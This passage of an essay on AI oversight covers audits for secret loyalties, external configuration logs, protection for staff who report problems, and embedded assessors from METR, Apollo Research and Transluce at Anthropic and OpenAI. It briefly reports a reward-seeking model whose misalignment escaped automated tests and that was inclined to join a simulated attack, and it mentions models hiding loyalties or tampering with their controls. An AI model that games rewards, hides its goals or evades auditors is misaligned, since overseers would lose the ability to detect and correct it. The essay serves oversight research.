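Such an inspection can also fail. Forethought warns that auditors may have weaker AI tools than the company they audit, or too little access to the model and its training data. Charnock and colleagues cite "Hacker-Opus", an Anthropic model that had learned to seek rewards. Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Seeking rewards isn't the same as loyalty to a person, but a deliberately hidden loyalty would probably be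 harder to find.

Configuration checks still matter for a model with no secret loyalty. If the model simply obeys its system prompt, whoever controls the prompt has most of the power that a secret loyalty would give them.

### Outside logs and protected staff

An outside log makes it harder for leaders to hide a change. The shop could send its accountant a digest of its running configuration every hour. The digest wouldn't reveal the prompt, but if someone later rewrote the shop's own records, those records would no longer match the accountant's. The owner could order staff to stop sending digests, but the accountant would notice the gap. To learn what had changed, the accountant would also need the right to see the files used to compute the digests.

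A log might show that the refund limit rose to 10,000 dollars on a Saturday, but an employee might also know that the owner ordered the change and told everyone to keep quiet. Employees like this are more likely to speak up if they can report to someone the owner can't dismiss and know they won't lose their jobs for it.

Outside scrutiny can be fragile because investigators depend on employees to explain a company's systems, and will learn less if those employees are afraid to talk. One such employee at OpenAI, Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI had fired them the week before and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also say that staff no longer knew the limits on working with outside safety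 organisations. This is one side of the dispute, and three people can't speak for the whole staff.

### Assessors inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced arrangements for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

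OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They have less access than employees do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access during a six-week pilot as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors and quotes what each will examine.

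| Assessor | Stated subject | Whether configuration changes might come up |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Possibly, since the subject is broad |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would detect it | If a model tampered with its own controls |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Unlikely |
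| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then a test of monitoring | Perhaps for the monitors' settings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Unlikely |

None of these descriptions mentions system prompts, permission settings or records of who changed them. The closest is the pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). That verification could include checking who can change an agent, but the pledge doesn't commit anyone to doing so.

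Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors examine agents' permissions and the records of how staff request, approve and review increases in those permissions. As of September 2026, they knew of no trial of such an assessment. They expect companies to be reluctant, because a description of access controls would help an intruder.

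Assessors also need someone to report bad findings to. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss a government examiner in the same way. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. This would help if a senior executive were the problem, unless the executive also controlled the committee.

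An assessor with an employee's access could become another route to the running configuration. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Central Bank's inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems. Assessors of agent configurations could usually have read-only access too, and run any live tests on a separate copy.

### Secrecy and speed

Confidentiality can leave the public with conclusions it can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected important findings, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

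OpenAI's terms also bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is where Forethought expects a secret loyalty to start. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

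Findings about who can change an agent should be easier to publish than findings about training methods. Knowing that 14 actors could each change an agent alone wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. It might help an intruder, so the company should have time to restrict that access first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before findings are published. For many permission settings, a few days could be enough, since changing the setting takes minutes.

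However, assessors can't keep up with every edit. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident and needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Waiting for an outside review of each prompt would also leave faulty prompts running longer. Assessors could instead check how routes are drawn and examine a sample of changes from a log that the company can't alter. With the log, assessors on a six-week visit could also examine changes from the other 46 weeks of the year.

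A company might edit its prompts every day but seldom need to appoint a repository administrator, replace the loader or suspend the two-person rule. It could give an outside assessor a day's notice of these rarer changes, except in an emergency, without delaying ordinary work.
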